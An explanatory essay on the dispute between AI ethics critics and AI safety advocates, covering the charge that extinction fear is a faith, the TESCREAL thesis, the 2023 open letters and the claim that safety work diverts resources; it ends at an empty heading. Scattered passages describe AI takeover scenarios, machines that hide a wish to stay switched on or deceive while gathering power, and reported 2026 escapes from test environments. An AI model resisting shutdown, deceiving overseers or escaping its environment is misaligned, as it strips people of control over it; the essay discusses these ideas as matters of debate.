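# AI ethics critics, the charge that fear of AI extinction is a faith, and the claim that it diverts resources

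## Who makes this argument, and in answer to whom?

AI ethics critics are scholars and advocates who work on the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) already causes, and who object to the prominence of the worry that AI could one day wipe out humanity. Some of them call that worry a cult, a secular religion or a faith. Many critics, including people who never use such words, also argue that concern about extinction takes money, attention and lawmaking away from bias, exploited labor and surveillance (the diversion claim). They direct this claim mainly at safety advocates, who treat extinction through AI as a serious problem and want to reduce the danger. The disagreement is older than today's chatbots, but it reached a wide public only in the spring of 2023, when safety advocates published two short documents that together drew tens of thousands of signatures.

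### The harms and the moral views behind them

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. In one common scenario, engineers build a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, its goals turn out to conflict with human survival, and it hacks into nuclear-weapons systems or develops a dangerous virus. Nothing like this has happened, so the case for the risk rests on inference from what AI systems do now and on arguments about what more capable ones would do.

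Present-day harms are those that AI systems and their makers already cause. For example, face recognition software can match a camera image to the wrong person, leading the police to accuse someone innocent. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru listed such accusations among the harms that regulators should address in a 2023 public conversation, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* She also spoke of the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs. Citing Karen Hao's reporting in The Wall Street Journal, she said that one of them had lost his family because of the mental state that five months of the work had left him in.

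*The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, an October 2026 article in The Nation, argues that a debate about machines escaping control leaves little room for systems that do harm by doing what their operators want. It cites the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI tool, Lavender, to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and another system, "Where's Daddy?", to track them until they entered their family homes, where the army bombed them.

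Effective altruism and longtermism come up constantly in this dispute. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it has become a large funder of AI safety work. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who now attacks the view, explains its appeal with a calculation. By one estimate, 10^58 people could live in the accessible universe in the future, while about 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today. If every possible future person counts as much as a living one, an action that lowers the probability of extinction by p secures, on average, p × 10^58 lives. This exceeds 1.3 billion when p is larger than about 10^-49, a change too small to ever measure. By this reasoning, almost any effort to prevent extinction does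 more good than ending poverty.

This is the strongest form of longtermism, as an opponent presents it. The milder claim, that the far future is *a* key priority, implies no such exchange rate. People can also fear extinction without being longtermists, since an AI that killed everyone within ten years would kill people alive today.

### The critics

Gebru is probably the best known of them. She co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. When colleagues there asked what they should worry about in large language models (the text-predicting programs behind chatbots), she had little to send them except tweets by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. She told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that she wrote to Bender asking for a paper she could cite instead. The result was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which Gebru, Bender and Mitchell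 wrote with the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major. "Stochastic parrot" is Bender's phrase for a program that strings words together by probability, without understanding them. Google demanded that Gebru take her name off the paper, and she refused. According to Time, she says Google fired her in 2020, while Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

Her dislike of effective altruism goes back further. In the Truthdig conversation, she recalled that more than ten years earlier, someone who had been to an effective altruism conference told her AI was the most important thing to work on. So many future people were at stake, the argument went, that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else. She found this ridiculous, but the people who believed it were then on the fringe of her field and she could avoid them. By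 2023 she no longer could, because they had funded the field's leading companies. These included Anthropic, which by her account had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. She felt that "they're actually preventing me from doing my job."

Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, belonged to the longtermist community for years and has given three reasons for leaving. First, they began to read scholars who were not white men, and the longtermist vision looked impoverished by comparison. Second, they studied population ethics, which asks how to value lives that do not yet exist, and found the arguments weaker than they had hoped. Third, they read about utopian movements that had turned violent, and saw in longtermism the same mix of a promised perfect future and a readiness to let ends justify means. Torres still favors long-term thinking,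 for instance about climate change and nuclear waste. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that, they argue, drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for AI able to do most of what people can do.

Bender mainly criticizes hype, meaning inflated claims about what the programs can do, whether they come from people selling the technology or people warning against it. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote a book on that theme, *The AI Con* (2025). Meredith Whittaker, whom Google pushed out, according to Gebru, because she spoke about its military uses of AI, focuses on the people AI already harms. Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes her on low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people whose existence AI systems already threaten or damage. She argues that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most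 privileged person in the entire world" implies that these people's troubles do not matter until they reach him. Her argument does not depend on whether AI could kill everyone. Even someone who thought extinction quite likely could accept it, provided that concern about extinction really does cause the waiting.

Only some of these critics call the fear of extinction a faith. Several people outside this circle make the diversion claim without mentioning religion. Techdirt's 2023 article *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking* includes two of them. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called the warnings of that spring "essentially misdirection" and asked for transparency about training data and for laws on where companies may use language models. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that the long-term concerns were valid, but that people had repeatedly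 and strategically used them to divert attention from present harms. He added that exaggerated fears would lead companies to lock their models down, which would make existing security risks harder to address.

### The letters of 2023

Luccioni and Narayanan were objecting to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The institute dates the letter 22 March, though DAIR says it was published on 28 March. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols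 for outside experts to audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

More than 2,000 people, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had signed the letter by the time the critics replied, and the count later passed 31,000. Musk's signature made the critics think less of the letter. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

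The letter's first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots" to support the statement that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. "Stochastic Parrots" had warned of nearly the reverse, that people credit such systems with a mind they do not have. Mitchell objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

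On 31 March DAIR (2023) published a joint reply to the letter by Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology but did not call it a religion or a cult. They also said the letter left out three harms: the exploitation of workers together with massive data theft, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

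That charge is too strong as worded. The pause letter's signatories did ask whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and they wrote that unelected tech leaders must not make such decisions alone. But the critics were right about workers and data. The institute's long list of demands includes nothing about the people who label data or the artists and writers whose work the companies take.

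In their reply, Gebru and her co-authors called for transparency rules that would ensure people always know when they are looking at synthetic media and require companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs. They wanted builders to be accountable for what their products put out, and they wanted rules against exploitative labor practices. They also wanted a say for the people AI systems affect most, such as immigrants facing "digital border walls", gig workers, and people who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering outputs. These demands reflected a disagreement with the institute about who is driving AI development. The institute described a race that had got out of control and a society that needed time to adapt, while Gebru and her co-authors saw a series of decisions that companies make for profit and that governments could regulate at any time.

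Two months later, on 30 May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a much shorter statement. Its 22 words said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not call for a law, a pause or funding. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the organizers hoped to "open up discussion".

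The critics' complaint about omission applies more to the 22-word statement, which mentions no present-day harm, than to the press release. In the release, the center also said that society must address the harms people already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, described misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. The chief executives' names raised a separate suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline that day whether this was a marketing ploy.

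### After the letters

By 2024, researchers were studying the habit of sorting people into "ethics" and "safety" camps. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) starts from the exchange over the pause letter and argues that the two camps are stereotypes that people then grow into. It argues that the vocabulary also sorts people. "Near-term" can suggest that those who care about bias are short-sighted, and "safety", if it refers only to extinction, implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the person it targets. Many critics, including Whittaker, also use "existential" for threats to the existence of particular people or communities.

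Bristow and colleagues identify probability as the root disagreement. Safety advocates generally expect that, if development continues, someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control. The critics think this is negligibly likely, or impossible, in the foreseeable future. This difference shapes each side's views on how urgent the matter is, how to divide resources, and whether the other side is sincere. On money and influence, Bristow and colleagues record that the critics see a better organized rival that recruits students, places sympathetic people in government and "hijacks" the conversation, while some safety advocates deny that there is an imbalance. There is also disagreement about whether the two causes compete for a fixed pool of resources.

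They also credit the critics with the point that, whoever is right about extinction, talk of it benefits technology companies by making their products sound powerful, helping them hire and raise money, and letting them call for regulation of future systems while avoiding rules on present ones. But they find much common ground. Both camps think that companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same policies. The paper maps public arguments and measures nothing. The three authors withheld some references to protect individuals, so a reader cannot trace every view they report to a person who holds it. They suggest, among other things, that researchers test whether the two causes actually compete for resources and attention.

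The dispute intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, in a year when both companies had admitted that their models had broken out of test environments. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that both men also said current models pose no such threat. The critics' answer had changed little since 2023. In Prospect, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned that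 regulation built around "a future fantasy" means giving up on governing the technology that already exists, and Bender complained about who was being treated as an expert in the news coverage.

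## In what sense do critics call fear of AI extinction a cult or a faith?

The critics use religious language in other texts and interviews, but not in their reply to the pause letter. The hosts and headline writers who present the critics tend to choose stronger words than the critics do.

### Who said "cult" and who said "religion"

Gebru used the phrase "secular religion" twice in the 2023 Truthdig conversation. After Torres went through the longtermist calculation about future people, she replied that it was "basically a secular religion" that suited large corporations and billionaires. She used the phrase again when talking about Bengio, who had suddenly gone into "full-blown Doomer mode" ("doomer" is a usually hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well cause extinction). Torres instead described "a kind of Messianism", the conviction of people in these circles that they personally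 will save humanity.

Torres has used Gebru's phrase in writing. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, they describe twentieth-century atheists who missed the meaning and hope that traditional religion provides and so "invented a new, secular religion". That passage is about transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to redesign the human species. Torres later extends the comparison to the whole TESCREAL bundle, calling it "essentially, a 'religion' for atheists".

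Neither Gebru nor Torres says "cult" in these two texts, but people who write about them or interview them do. David Z. Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, offered readers a map of "the Cult of the Techno-Utopia", and the host who introduced Torres on Truthout spoke of "cult-ish ideas" from Silicon Valley. In November 2026 the podcast host Gil Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, promised that Gebru would break down "the cult-like behavior of tech CEOs". In her first answers, Gebru instead talks about "magical machine gods" that do not exist and billionaires who see themselves as "the vanguards of humanity". Duran then jokes about an early investment in "a Harry Potter sex cult in Berkeley". The headline of an episode with Torres, The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, is also the publisher's wording.

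Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whom the critics also oppose, has made the bluntest use of "cult" against people who fear extinction. He is an accelerationist, meaning that he wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible with few restrictions. In April 2026, on the day someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's gate, Andreessen wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

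Gebru and Torres mostly say "religion" rather than "cult", and they mostly apply the word to belief in AGI as a whole, not just to fear of extinction. Those who hold that belief include people who expect paradise as well as people who expect death. Only Gebru's remark about Bengio treats the fear alone as the sign of a faith.

The vocabulary also combines charges that need different evidence. A cult is an insular group that controls its members. A religion, as these critics use the word, promises salvation, foretells an apocalypse, looks to a godlike being and gives a chosen few a special role. Gebru and Torres also describe an ideology that can be traced through the particular people who passed it on, perhaps along with old prejudices. A movement could have prejudiced origins without controlling anybody, and a researcher who belongs to no community could hold beliefs that look religious.

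### Control over members

A critic would need evidence about life inside a movement to show that it is a cult, such as how it treats members who disagree and how hard it is to leave. Gebru and Torres offer only a little of this. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru said that these people "all go to the same conferences". Torres added that the Future of Humanity Institute, founded by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, had shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most academic fields would have similar ties.

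The most serious example is a scoring system reported by Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist. She said the Centre for Effective Altruism tried out a measure of people's expected long-term value that took account of IQ. According to Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres's work, a person with an IQ of 100 would have lost points. Torres writes that people would also have gained points for working on AGI safety and lost them for working on global poverty or climate change. A movement that grades its people by whether they work on its preferred problem deserves scrutiny. But this was a trial, and Gebru and Torres do not show that anyone lost a job, money or friends because of it.

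Other evidence suggests that the movement has little control. Torres left for three reasons, all to do with books and arguments, and does not describe anyone pressing them to stay. Torres has since received death threats and harassment, which could count as punishment for leaving. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that harassment is common all over the internet and that no thinker in these movements, major or minor, supports it. Brennan is a rationalist writer and so an interested party, but they describe the social life from inside. They told Religion News Service that they regularly go to Bay Area parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". People under tight control do not disagree like that. Gebru also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio used to belong to the TESCREAL bundle, so two of the most prominent people to sound the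 alarm came from outside it.

### Heaven, a demon and a machine god

Torres argues that the bundle is a religion mainly by pointing out similarities. Christianity promises eternal life, and many transhumanists hope to achieve it through technology. Those who die too early can have an organization called Alcor freeze their bodies for later revival, which Torres compares to resurrection. In Torres's comparison, AGI takes the place of God because its builders expect it to know everything and solve every problem. If it turns on them, it becomes a demon, the word Musk used when he warned about AI. Torres also told Religion News Service that the singularity (the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence) resembles the Rapture, and that visions of AI catastrophe resemble the final judgment. To show that the bundle has a chosen few, Torres quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who once worked on AI safety with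 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, and who wrote that the world must be saved by "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers".

Scholars of religion noticed the resemblance long before ChatGPT. In 2008 Robert Geraci published "Apocalyptic AI" in the Journal of the American Academy of Religion, where he discussed the paradise that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil expected from intelligent machines. Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, cites Geraci and applies the comparison to fear as well as hope. Thelot begins with millenarianism, the belief that a cataclysm will come first and a perfect age after it, and finds the same six steps in most millenarian stories:

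1. The present world is corrupt.
2. A prophecy warns of what is coming.
3. A period of trials follows.
4. Humanity's survival is at stake.
5. A divine or higher power intervenes.
6. A perfect age begins.

In Thelot's AI version, human bodies are frail and mortal, and technology promises to free people from them. Then machines take jobs and upset society, and a superintelligence that does not share human values threatens everyone. Finally, a brilliant researcher works out how to give it human values, and an age of abundance begins. Thelot also compares the superintelligence to the Antichrist because it deceives people while it gathers power.

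From these similarities Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". The six steps are too general to support this. Thelot's own secular example of the fifth step is scientists who discover at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, so a story can fit this pattern and still be true. Thelot also mentions Wikipedia's list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, most of them religious. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date for the end, but a weaker reason to distrust a forecast based on how a machine behaves.

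The steps also fit some people better than others. In the doomer story, as Thelot tells it, the superintelligence outsmarts humanity and destroys it, and nobody intervenes and no perfect age follows. The full sequence describes someone who expects danger on the way to paradise and believes his own researchers can steer through it, and who is therefore more likely to run an AI company than to campaign against one.

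Writers who study or practice religion disagree about what unites the supposed faith. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain affiliated with Harvard, told Religion News Service that the bundle was "incredibly religious" and had more influence than most of the world's religions. He sees doomers and accelerationists as rival denominations. A Christian blogger, in Patheos' *TESCREAL* (2026), likewise calls the bundle eschatological, or concerned with the end of the world, and notes that it has sects. But the blogger says fear of extinction unites the seven ideologies, while Torres says hope for a technological utopia does. If Torres is right, people who fear AI but want no such utopia do not belong to the faith.

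Brennan replies that atheists have sought meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in this. "I'm all for religion," they write, if a community working for a better world counts as one. This answers Torres's claim that atheists invented a religion because their lives lacked hope. It does not address frozen bodies, immortality or an all-knowing machine, which go well beyond wanting a better world. But those are transhumanist hopes, and Brennan says it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

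The critics would most need evidence that people hold the belief as a creed, because it gives them comfort or importance, and keep it when the facts go against it. Torres can cite their own experience of growing up in an evangelical church, losing that faith, and taking up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole". This is honest testimony, but it is about one person, who later changed their mind. Yudkowsky's case is harder to interpret. According to Globaia, he once predicted the singularity for 2025. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres said that Yudkowsky's views shifted in the early 2000s, when he began to fear that the singularity he had looked forward to might destroy humanity. Someone defending a fixed creed would be unlikely to start fearing what it promised, but Yudkowsky still thought that everything depended on AI.

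### Seven ideologies and their ancestry

Gebru and Torres have done far more to document the ancestry of these ideas than to show that they form a religion. Their paper on it appeared in the online journal First Monday in April 2024. Anuja Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, writes that they worked from texts by the leading figures, investigative reporting on money and projects, and histories of eugenics. The acronym has eight letters for seven movements, because effective altruism takes two of them. In rough order of appearance, the movements are:

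- Transhumanism would use technology to turn people into "posthumans" with much longer lives and greater mental powers. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957.
- Extropianism was the first organized transhumanist movement, with a libertarian trust in free markets and limitless growth. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its institute in 1988.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that self-improving AI will bring on change too fast for humans to comprehend, and that people should help this happen. Kurzweil expects it in 2045.
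- Cosmism, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set it out in 2010, looks forward to uploaded minds that spread through space and re-engineer the universe itself.
- Rationalism is a community that grew up around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, where people try to reason with less bias.
- Effective altruism applies similar methods to doing good.
- Longtermism grew out of effective altruism.

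Gebru and Torres trace the line back to the eugenicists. The first wave of eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, and in it governments and reformers tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second wave, which they date to the 1990s, followed genetic engineering and other technologies that might improve a person within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves, because Huxley was both a transhumanist and a eugenicist, and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. In *Transhumanism*, the theologian Oliver Dürr also finds eugenics in the history of transhumanist thought.

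The paper also argues that the old attitudes survived, and Globaia gives specific examples. Bostrom's influential 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than more intelligent people, alongside nuclear war and a takeover by superintelligence. On the Extropian mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and some members worried that the media would brand them neo-eugenicists. Torres also found a racist email that Bostrom had sent to the list, and Bostrom has apologized for it. These documents support the claim of descent well, at least for the early movements and for Bostrom.

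The claimed lineage is weaker for the last ideologies in the acronym. Gebru said in the Truthdig conversation that the last three do not have to be transhumanist, and that the urge to maximize some kind of utility ran through all seven. If she is right, not all seven descend from Huxley's ideas, and the link to effective altruism must depend on shared people and a shared interest in IQ. Torres's Truthdig essay also defines "TESCREAList" loosely, as anyone linked to more than one of the seven. A person who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities through effective altruism would qualify, and so be associated with plans to colonize the galaxy.

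Brennan mainly objects to this kind of merging. They grant that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share: that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours can and should spread to the stars. But a medieval peasant would also see that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. The term "liberal democracy" would help him, but it would not follow that the two parties hold a single doctrine. Brennan thinks Torres treats premises that opponents share as if they were a common creed.

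The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the label is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that "polemical" is in the eye of the beholder, and that anger is reasonable toward powerful people with outrageous and often racist views. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres argue only that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, and they accept that many people trying to build it do not subscribe to them. Torres also accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit.

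Tracing the origins of the fear of AI extinction, however accurately, can't settle whether AI is dangerous. Removing "dysgenic pressures" from Bostrom's list would change nothing in the argument about superintelligence. A hostile historian could likewise trace the critics' suspicion of progress to old Christian quarrels about whether people can build God's kingdom on earth, and their complaints about face recognition would be as sound as before. The origins of these ideas matter more to the question of whose idea of a good future the AI companies are pursuing, and the paper is strongest on that question.

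### Utopia and apocalypse as one belief

The paper's central claim about fear is that the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". Leading figures say that an AGI with the right values could solve all of humanity's problems and that one with the wrong values will probably bring doom. Many of them conclude that the benefits are worth the risk. Gebru applied this argument to Musk in 2023, disagreeing with people who called him inconsistent for warning about AI while starting AI companies. She said he warns of apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading company and then announces his own. Three years later she made the point more generally to Duran, describing a coded message that "the good guys" will bring utopia if they control the machine god and that anyone else will bring disaster.

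Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do everything is "unscoped", so nobody can design proper tests for what people should and should not use it for. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. The point about testing does not depend on any belief about religion or eugenics, and many safety advocates would accept it. A company that presents its product as a danger to the species can also call itself a safety organization, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the movement of using the language of safety "to evade accountability".

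The coin is a fair picture of people who hold both beliefs, as some founders of AI companies do, but a poor one of people who hold only the fear. According to Brennan, Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Someone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who does not will worry more about climate change. Brennan adds that people who worry about AI generally expect the danger soon and do not reshape their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. If so, their argument does not depend on assuming a glorious future.

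Torres shares the fear of extinction, which makes it hard to define the faith by that fear. They believe that any attempt to realize the techno-utopian vision will end in human extinction. Even in the best outcome of the AGI race, they told Religion News Service, our species would be "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to the position of Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely.

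Torres and Brennan disagree about what would count as extinction. Torres thinks that replacing humans with digital posthumans would end humanity, and that people who want this therefore favor extinction. Brennan calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met" and thinks that an uploaded mind with Brennan's memories and personality could still be Brennan. Whether such a mind would be the same person is an old puzzle in philosophy, and people also disagree about it outside the debate over TESCREAL.

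## How does the argument get from faith to diverted resources?

Suppose Gebru and Torres are right that belief in AGI works like a religion. It does not follow that anyone studying bias or surveillance has lost a dollar because of it. A faith can leave other causes alone, and an entirely secular cause can crowd out its neighbors. The critics seldom spell out the steps in between. Pieced together from what several of them have said, the argument runs roughly as follows, though perhaps no single critic would accept every line:

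1. People fear extinction from AI on grounds closer to faith than to evidence.
2. Their fear draws money, public attention and lawmakers' time.
3. All of these are limited, so whatever one cause gains, another loses.
4. Without the fear, the same money, attention and time would have gone to present-day harms.
5. Present-day harms have the better claim to them.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the diversion claim, and they don't depend on the other two. Even if every safety advocate reasoned carefully from excellent evidence, their success could still leave fewer resources for people who study face recognition. Step 5 turns the diversion into a complaint. A hospital that buys vaccines instead of beds also diverts money, but people object only if they think the beds mattered more.

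### What the charge of faith adds

The charge of faith mainly supports step 5. If people fear extinction only because the fear gives their lives meaning, then harms that journalists and researchers have documented should obviously come first. But each camp has psychological explanations for the other's views. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru wondered whether scientists took up the fear because they wanted to "feel super important". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mostly on the safety side, speculates that some critics have opened so many talks with jokes about Terminator films that they have come to believe the jokes. He also speculates that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups struggle to make sense of a danger that kills everyone alike. Even if both diagnoses were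 accurate, neither would be evidence about how dangerous AI is.

So to support step 5, a critic has to find a flaw in the argument for the risk. In his version of that argument, Häggström claims that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world, that people could do this fairly soon, and that such a machine may put its goals above human welfare unless its builders take great care over those goals.

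To argue that AI could surpass human intelligence, Häggström points out that evolution produced the human brain by a crude search and is unlikely to have hit on the best possible brain. He admits that the timing is very uncertain. To argue that such AI could be dangerous, he relies on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that a machine can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He grants that nobody has proved these ideas the way one proves a theorem.

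All of these claims are open to ordinary objections. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that killing people is wrong. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values, since a machine could know what humans consider wrong without caring. He complains that critics of the safety field rarely argue at this level. Whittaker did give reasons in a May 2023 interview, Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She saw no evidence that large models have a "spark of consciousness", and she said people can still unplug the servers. Her first reason does not address Häggström's claims, which do not mention consciousness. The second does, but safety advocates reply that a machine that wanted to stay switched on would have reason to hide this until nobody could unplug it.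 That reply assumes machines will become that capable, which the critics reject.

### A cause that suits billionaires

Gebru also uses the charge of faith in step 2, to explain where the money comes from. She argues that this faith requires very little of rich people. They can believe that humanity needs their intellect and money to avert a catastrophe, without having to believe that they shouldn't be billionaires or that they should give their wealth to people who are alive now. Her example was Musk, who, she said, had faced the biggest racial discrimination case in California's history over the treatment of his workers. If he believes that he is needed to save the species, he can regard what happens in his own factory as a small concern.

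Torres described the same effect more philosophically, arguing that a cosmic perspective inclines people to trivialize anything short of extinction. From that perspective, they said, even the Second World War and the 1918 flu become, in Bostrom's phrase, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres did not accuse longtermists of thinking such disasters harmless.

This plausibly explains why the cause attracts rich donors, but it makes step 4 harder to believe. If billionaires pay to prevent extinction because that cause leaves their wealth and factories alone, they probably wouldn't have paid for campaigns against their own labor practices instead. They would more likely have found another flattering cause or kept the money. Effective altruists might well have given elsewhere, but many of them also support charities for the world's poor. Their money would probably have gone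 to a cause like malaria prevention, with little going to researchers working on biased software.

Gebru's explanation accounts for diverted pressure better than it accounts for diverted donations. If talk of saving humanity gives a company's owner moral cover, reporters and employees may press him less about how he runs the company. Without that cover, he might have to answer them, even if he never donated any money.

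Gebru cited Hinton as an example of safety advocates dismissing present-day harms. She said he had told CNN that her concerns were "minuscule" compared to his, but he did not use that word in the transcript (CNN, 2023). The presenter asked Hinton, who had just left Google, whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers like Gebru. Hinton answered that they had "rather different concerns from mine", and that theirs "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. So Gebru exaggerated, though she was right that he ranked her concerns below his own. Taken literally, his remark means only that bias will not end the species, which nobody disputes. Whittaker, who also uses "existential" for threats to particular groups, took it as a judgment of importance. She told Fast Company that she understood him to mean the harms were not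 existential to him.

Another of Hinton's remarks from 2023 suggests that Whittaker was partly right about him. He told Rolling Stone that humanity faced a graver threat from machines that might outsmart and replace it than from biased ones, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström quotes this in full and accuses Gebru and Torres of maliciously cutting the last 14 words in their TESCREAL paper. Whatever their motive, the cut makes Hinton seem to dismiss harms that he ranked second but still called urgent. Ranking a problem second does not in itself divert resources from it, but it might do so indirectly if lawmakers hear the ranking from the field's most famous scientist and forget that he also called the harms urgent.

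Gebru also described a way for talk of superintelligence to do harm without diverting resources. If OpenAI can make people believe it is building something superintelligent, she argued, they will also trust its lesser products. Her example was OpenAI's tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT. People used such tools to accuse students of cheating, including some who had written their own essays, and OpenAI later quietly withdrew its detector. A teacher who trusts a faulty detector harms the student, and the harm would be just as bad if the safety field had never received any money.

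### Counting with and without future people

In the critics' case, the word "faith" best fits a calculation. Torres gives 10^58 as the number of people who could yet live. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by 10^-20, or one part in a hundred billion billion, therefore "saves" 10^38 lives on average.

10^58 × 10^-20 = 10^38 lives.

The 1.3 billion people in multidimensional poverty are fewer by a factor of nearly 10^29. Nobody could show that a given project had failed to lower the risk by so small an amount, so any project with some account of how it might prevent extinction ranks above any project for people alive today, whatever the facts about either. If someone allocated money this way, work on present-day harms would never get priority.

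Without the future people, the arithmetic looks very different. About 8 billion people are alive today. If the chance that AI kills them all is 1 percent, the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million.

This is an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast, since in 99 cases out of 100 nobody dies. The 1 percent is only illustrative. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent would give over 800 million, while a chance of one in a million would give 8,000. The project that lowers the risk by 10^-20 now saves less than a billionth of a life on average, so it is worthless, which matches common sense.

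Present-day harms could come out ahead in the second sum. A funder would have to estimate how likely extinction is and how much a particular project would reduce the risk, and either estimate could favor the critics. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, much of the case for spending heavily to prevent it disappears, but if it is several percent, the concern is hard to call a luxury. Bristow and colleagues found that this disagreement over probability underlies the whole dispute. Refuting longtermism would not settle it, because the 80 million are people already alive.

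Because of this, Häggström has lost his enthusiasm for using the longtermist argument in public debate, though he used to make it himself and still thinks it is valid. To him, appealing to generations thousands or millions of years away seems a roundabout way of saying that AI might kill us and the people we love within years. He thinks it may even persuade critics that the matter can wait. He cites the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley for a similar view.

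Not everyone has followed this advice, so the critics are objecting to reasoning that some people use. But to show that longtermist reasoning diverts resources, they would need to find grants or laws that nobody would have supported for the sake of living people alone.

### Believers and tacticians

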